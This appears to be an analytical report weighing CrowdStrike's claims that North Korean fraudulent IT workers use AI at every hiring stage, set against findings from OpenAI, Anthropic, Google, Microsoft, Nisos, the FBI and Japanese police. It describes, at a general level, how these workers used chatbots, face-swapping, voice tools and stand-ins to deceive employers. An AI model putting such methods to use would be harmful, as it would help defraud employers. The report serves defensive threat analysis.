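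The ranking may also be out of date. In late October 2026, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* described a Chinese group that attacked several high-value targets using an AI-driven tool called ARTEX, together with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. If proficiency means having AI help carry out the attack itself, that campaign shows greater proficiency than anything CrowdStrike has reported about the fraudulent employees.

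### AI "at every stage"

The phrase "at every stage of the hiring and employment process" can mean that, for each stage, at least one worker used AI. The evidence supports this if Google's and OpenAI's findings are counted along with CrowdStrike's. The phrase can also mean that workers typically used AI from application through daily work, which is how it reads beside a figure of 320 infiltrated companies. CrowdStrike has published nothing that establishes that such use was typical.

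To do so, CrowdStrike would have to take a sample of its cases and record whether the worker had used AI at each stage. Employers could supply the application documents and any recordings of the interviews. To show that AI also *caused* the growth, CrowdStrike would have to make a further comparison, such as the success rates of applicants who used AI and those who did not. Even then, the phrase would not cover much of the scheme, because CrowdStrike presents no evidence that AI is used to host the laptops or move the wages to North Korea, which are both essential steps.

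CrowdStrike is more careful in the body of its 2025 report than in the headline claims. It acknowledges that "some specific technical implementation details remain speculative", but considers the overall picture clear because the evidence comes from several sources. It also writes that attackers in general use generative AI to enhance their existing methods rather than replace them, and that AI-generated code still needs considerable human expertise to be effective. This fits FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which was already using false identities, remote jobs and laptop farms before the new tools made particular steps easier.

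### CrowdStrike's advice to employers

The 2025 report makes six recommendations for countering the group's insiders. Before hiring, CrowdStrike advises employers to investigate applicants' backgrounds rigorously, check their online professional profiles against other evidence, and include real-time deepfake challenges in interviews, which might involve asking the candidate to make a movement that face-swapping software handles badly. After hiring, it advises them to look for attempts to disguise a location or get around security software, check USB devices and other accessories, and monitor communication channels for unusual translation activity or one person running several accounts. It also recommends training hiring managers and IT staff to recognise insiders who use AI.

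Some of this advice has limits. A deepfake challenge won't detect a paid American who shows their real face in the interview. Translation activity is common among honest employees who work in a second language, so it can justify a closer look but not an accusation. The disguised capture cards weaken the check on accessories, since an employer who relies on the device's name will see a webcam. A fake company could confirm a false work history, so it is safer to contact former employers through independently found contact details than through those on the résumé.

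According to Otto, the FBI warns that no single sign is enough to identify these workers and that blunt filters would exclude qualified applicants, so it recommends several layers of checks throughout employment. Most of CrowdStrike's measures fit that approach, and many, such as looking for unexplained remote-control devices, apply whether or not the worker uses AI.

The general recommendations in CrowdStrike's 2026 report are less useful against fraudulent employees. They cover securing AI development tools and scanning code repositories, which would help against the January and February attacks. They include no advice on checking applicants, although CrowdStrike names FAMOUS CHOLLIMA in the same report as the most active group targeting technology companies.

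## What AI developers, other security companies and US agencies report about the same methods

CrowdStrike sees little of what the workers do before somebody switches on an employer's laptop. AI developers can read what a worker typed into a chatbot while preparing a job application. Microsoft and Okta can see the accounts that workers create, and police can search a laptop farm. These organisations can observe most of the stages that CrowdStrike had to infer, but some of them cannot be sure that the people they observed were North Korean.

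### What the workers asked AI models to do

OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025) gives the most detailed account of the application stage. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that seemed to belong to two groups, core operators and contractors. The core operators tried to automate résumé writing by combining job descriptions, skill templates and profiles of invented people. They also drafted advertisements for contractors and text about recruiting Americans to receive company laptops. The apparent contractors completed application tasks and wrote messages asking the operators about their pay. Some signs suggested that people in Africa were posing as applicants.

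The users also had ChatGPT answer coding assignments and live interview questions based on an uploaded résumé, which would help a candidate keep their answers consistent with an invented career. For use after being hired, they asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country and wrote programs that move the mouse or keep a computer awake.

OpenAI wrote that the users "attempted to use AI at each step of the employment process". CrowdStrike's 2025 Threat Hunting Report, which cites OpenAI, later made almost the same claim about FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. OpenAI, however, could not determine the users' nationality or location, and could not assess whether they succeeded.

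Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers less of the process but ties the activity more firmly to North Korea, because Google examined groups it already tracked. One of those groups used Google's Gemini model to draft cover letters, look up average salaries and ask about jobs on LinkedIn.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes North Korean operators who used Claude to pass technical assessments and, once hired, to do the work. They apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea previously had to train such workers for years, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed this bottleneck. The report is the best outside support for CrowdStrike's conclusion that the workers "require GenAI to complete their work".

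Other evidence suggests that many workers are capable developers. The FBI and its partner governments wrote in their July 2026 alert that the workers "often possess high-level skills", and Google Cloud lists projects that included smart contracts for the Solana blockchain and a web application that used AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's evidence, which shows that some workers depend on AI but not how many. An AI developer is more likely to notice the users who depend on its model most, while a skilled programmer who asks for an occasional correction looks like any other customer.

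OpenAI's more recent reports add little about the scheme. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observes that attackers usually combine AI with older tools and may use different models for different tasks. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers Chinese propaganda, and its October report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), covers Russian and Iranian propaganda. The workers may still be using AI, since OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and a banned user can switch to another company's model or run a downloaded one that no developer monitors.

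### Applications, photographs and rehearsals

According to *People, Process, Personas* by the security company Nisos, one group of 22 operatives submitted more than 170,000 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 offers. *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the operatives had more than 21,645 interviews and used AI-generated résumés and AI interview coaching.

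These figures work out to about 25 applications and three interviews a day for each operative. Roughly one application in eight led to an interview, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer. Some interviews may have been successive rounds for the same job. Even at three rounds per job, the operatives would have failed about 94 times for every offer. The résumés were evidently good enough to pass many first screenings, but live conversation remained a serious obstacle despite the coaching. Measuring how much AI helped would require the same group's results without it.

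The 76 offers average about 3.5 per operative, close to CrowdStrike's estimate that a worker holds three or four jobs at once. This is only weak support for that estimate, because the offers came over ten months and some jobs may have ended before others began.

AI interview coaching also has an older equivalent in prepared scripts. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found exposed files containing résumés under several identities, common interview questions with prepared answers, and scripts. Unlike a script, a language model can answer questions that nobody anticipated.

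Okta's *How AI Services Power the DPRK's IT Contracting Scams* (April 2025) reports that facilitators used AI services to rehearse interviews and improve applications, and that they managed messages for many fake candidates through a single tool. CrowdStrike relied on this research for its claim that workers use AI-enhanced chat applications to manage several jobs at once.

Microsoft and Security Alliance have better evidence of altered photographs than CrowdStrike, which had only matched the workers' email addresses to a photo editor's user database. In a June 2025 study of the group it calls Jasper Sleet, Microsoft reported finding a collection of the workers' real and AI-enhanced pictures. The workers had used face-swapping software to put their own faces on stolen identity documents. Security Alliance monitored several workers and also saw them alter personal photographs with AI. These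 findings support CrowdStrike's inference about what the photo editor was for.

Huntress, a security company that protects other companies' customers, investigated several of these workers after they gained access to company systems. Its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes the signs that could identify them. Like CrowdStrike, Huntress observes the scheme mainly from the employer's side.

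### Government warnings from 2022 to 2026

The United States published its first detailed advisory on the workers in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. South Korea followed in December, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter. WaterISAC's *FBI PSA* (2023) reports that the two advisories explained how the workers operate and listed warning signs for employers and freelancing platforms. The two governments updated the list in October 2023.

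In June 2022 the FBI reported complaints about people using deepfakes and stolen personal data to apply for remote IT jobs. Tech Newsday's *Stolen PII And Deepfakes Used To Apply For Remote Jobs* repeated the warning. The FBI did not attribute those applications to North Korea. In May 2024 it warned specifically about North Korean workers and focused on the Americans who received the workers' laptops, some of whom did not know whom they were helping.

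The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025), a notice from January, covers the theft of company data for ransom. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that the FBI's guidance also warned of AI and face-swapping in video interviews. In July, the FBI (2025) wrote again about American helpers. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025) reports that the FBI's guidance that summer included a hand test for exposing AI-generated video and a warning about people hired only to pass the interview.

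The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts ten allied countries that joined the United States in issuing the alert of 31 July 2026. The governments wrote that the workers' "increasingly sophisticated methods" include AI. They listed unnatural language as a warning sign but cautioned that language models can produce convincing profiles and messages. An employer who screens for bad English will therefore miss workers who use such a model and may reject honest applicants who write without one.

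Japanese police supplied more direct evidence in September 2026. They had shut down a laptop farm for the first time, one run by a Japanese national, and learned how workers prepared for interviews with Japanese companies. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that the workers used face-swapping software, AI translation tools and a speech program that gave them Japanese pronunciation. The speech program matters because a candidate must also say the translated answers convincingly.

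Police published a joint advisory about WaterPlum, another name for the fake-recruiter campaign Contagious Interview. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) lists agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany as its issuers. The agencies estimated that WaterPlum had infected at least 30,000 devices between December 2025 and July 2026 and stolen money or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets.

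The advisory also supports CrowdStrike's decision to track the recruiters and the fraudulent employees under one name. Both had used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms or apply to Japanese cryptocurrency companies, and North Koreans had used documents stolen from infected job seekers to get hired elsewhere. The stolen documents imply closer cooperation than the shared addresses, which are weak evidence on their own. The agencies placed WaterPlum and several IT worker schemes under a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which fits CrowdStrike's assessment. They did not say that all such schemes belong to the bureau, so some workers may report to other bodies.

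### Deepfaked interviews and hired stand-ins

The Japanese police, the FBI and the security company ESET have all reported deepfakes in North Korean workers' interviews. According to Biometric Update, ESET found workers swapping their faces in real time to match the person they were impersonating. CrowdStrike's evidence of a download and a paid subscription is consistent with these reports.

In a test by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, a researcher with no experience of image manipulation needed 70 minutes and a five-year-old computer to create a deepfake identity fit for a live interview (*False Face*, 2025). A worker could therefore do the same without special skill or equipment, but the test does not show that any worker did, or that an employer would have offered the researcher a job.

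In June 2025, Microsoft reported that it had seen the workers experiment with voice-changing software but had not seen them combine an AI voice with AI video. It warned that this combination might one day let them do interviews without stand-ins. Judging by the Japanese laptop farm, some workers seem to have since assembled most of the necessary tools, but Greig's account does not establish that they used them all in the same interview.

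They still use stand-ins, and the July 2026 alert describes them as increasingly likely to send proxies to interviews. In its October notice, the FBI reported that dozens of teams were paying people for a growing range of tasks. Some freelancers in South Asia and West Africa attend interviews, while others fill in as many applications as they can by hand in a set time. OpenAI saw operators trying to automate that same task, so cheap labour is still an alternative to AI even for work that AI does well.

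The FBI says North Korean IT workers hire more helpers to evade improved detection, recover from police action and hold more jobs at once. Human helpers can also do things that software cannot, such as give fingerprints. But hiring an American for every interview would be expensive when a group attends thousands and fails nearly all of them. Workers plausibly handle early interviews themselves with AI assistance and pay for a stand-in when a job looks within reach or the employer wants to meet them, though there are no published figures to test this against.

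Nobody has published a count of deepfaked interviews or of interviews attended by stand-ins, and the number of reports is a poor substitute because stand-ins are easier for the FBI to find. The FBI can search an American facilitator's home and question the owner, whereas face-swapping software may run only on a computer in China or North Korea. Even a known facilitator can be hard to classify, because some later claim that they were victims of identity theft (Fortune, 2026).

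The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) describes a scheme by another North Korean group, which CrowdStrike calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA. The hackers played secretly recorded webcam footage of real people in fake meetings. Strange video on a call is therefore not proof of a deepfake, because it may be a recording.

### Stricter screening and honest applicants

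The July 2026 alert urges platforms to check identity documents more strictly and to require in-person interviews. Kim, a trade lawyer at Baker McKenzie, relays further advice to check whether employees share bank details and to send equipment only to the address on an employee's identity document. Each measure makes the scheme harder, but none fully prevents it, because a proxy can attend the interview and a forger can print the laptop farm's address on the document.

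The FBI warns that aggressive controls could exclude honest applicants, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose one applicant in 200 is a North Korean worker, and a check catches 90% of these workers but wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag 45 of the 50 North Korean workers and 199 honest applicants, so more than four out of five flagged applicants would be honest.

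A second check with the same error rates, applied only to those already flagged, would leave about 41 North Korean workers and four honest people flagged. This is the reasoning behind the FBI's layered checks, which it calls "identity in depth". The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. But an honest immigrant might use translation software, connect through a VPN and have an employment history that is hard to confirm, and so fail several checks for the same reason. The second check would then clear fewer innocent people than the example suggests.

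The FBI also advises against relying on lists of names that the workers have used. Many of those names belong to real people whose identities the workers stole. An employer who blocks those names could deny a job to a victim of the scheme while the worker moves on to another name.

### How much of the agreement is independent

CrowdStrike cites Google, OpenAI and Okta, so their agreement with CrowdStrike partly repeats the same evidence. In *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), an earlier case study from February with the same main title, OpenAI in turn assessed the accounts it had banned by their resemblance to methods that Microsoft and Google had already linked to North Korea. If those descriptions also fit ordinary job fraud, OpenAI could have included unrelated fraudsters, and CrowdStrike would have repeated the mistake by citing OpenAI.

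OpenAI's observations of how people used its models are first-hand evidence, even if it relies on others to identify those people. The table compares CrowdStrike's basis for each claim with evidence from other sources.

| Use of AI | CrowdStrike's basis | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters | Cited from Google and OpenAI | Google and OpenAI's user records; Nisos |
| Altered photographs | Inferred from accounts with a photo editor | Microsoft; Security Alliance; ESET |
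| Coding tests and interview answers | Cited from OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic's user records; Nisos |
| Face-swapping in interviews | Inferred from searches, a download and a payment | FBI; Japanese police; ESET |
| Workplace messages and translation | Observed in investigations | Anthropic's user records |
| Code written on the job | Stated without a source | Anthropic's user records |

Except for Nisos' investigation, the outside reports on résumés rely on CrowdStrike's own evidence. Agreement between CrowdStrike and the other sources is stronger evidence for photographs and workplace messages, because they started from different records. Anthropic also provides the evidence on coding that CrowdStrike lacks.

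Government findings are not fully independent of the industry's either. Japan's National Police Agency (2026) credits the findings in the WaterPlum advisory to both police investigations and information from private companies. The laptop farm is valuable evidence because the police raided it themselves and did not have to infer a worker's methods from an employer's computer.

The sources also describe video tools that do not depend on AI. In 2025 OpenAI saw users researching OBS Studio, VDO.Ninja and video capture loops, which can feed chosen video into a call. The FBI now lists OBS Studio with a VDO.Ninja plugin among the programs that workers abuse on company devices, and CrowdStrike found capture cards disguised as webcams. Together, the chatbot prompts, FBI cases and employers' hardware are good evidence that workers manipulate video connections, with or without a face swap.
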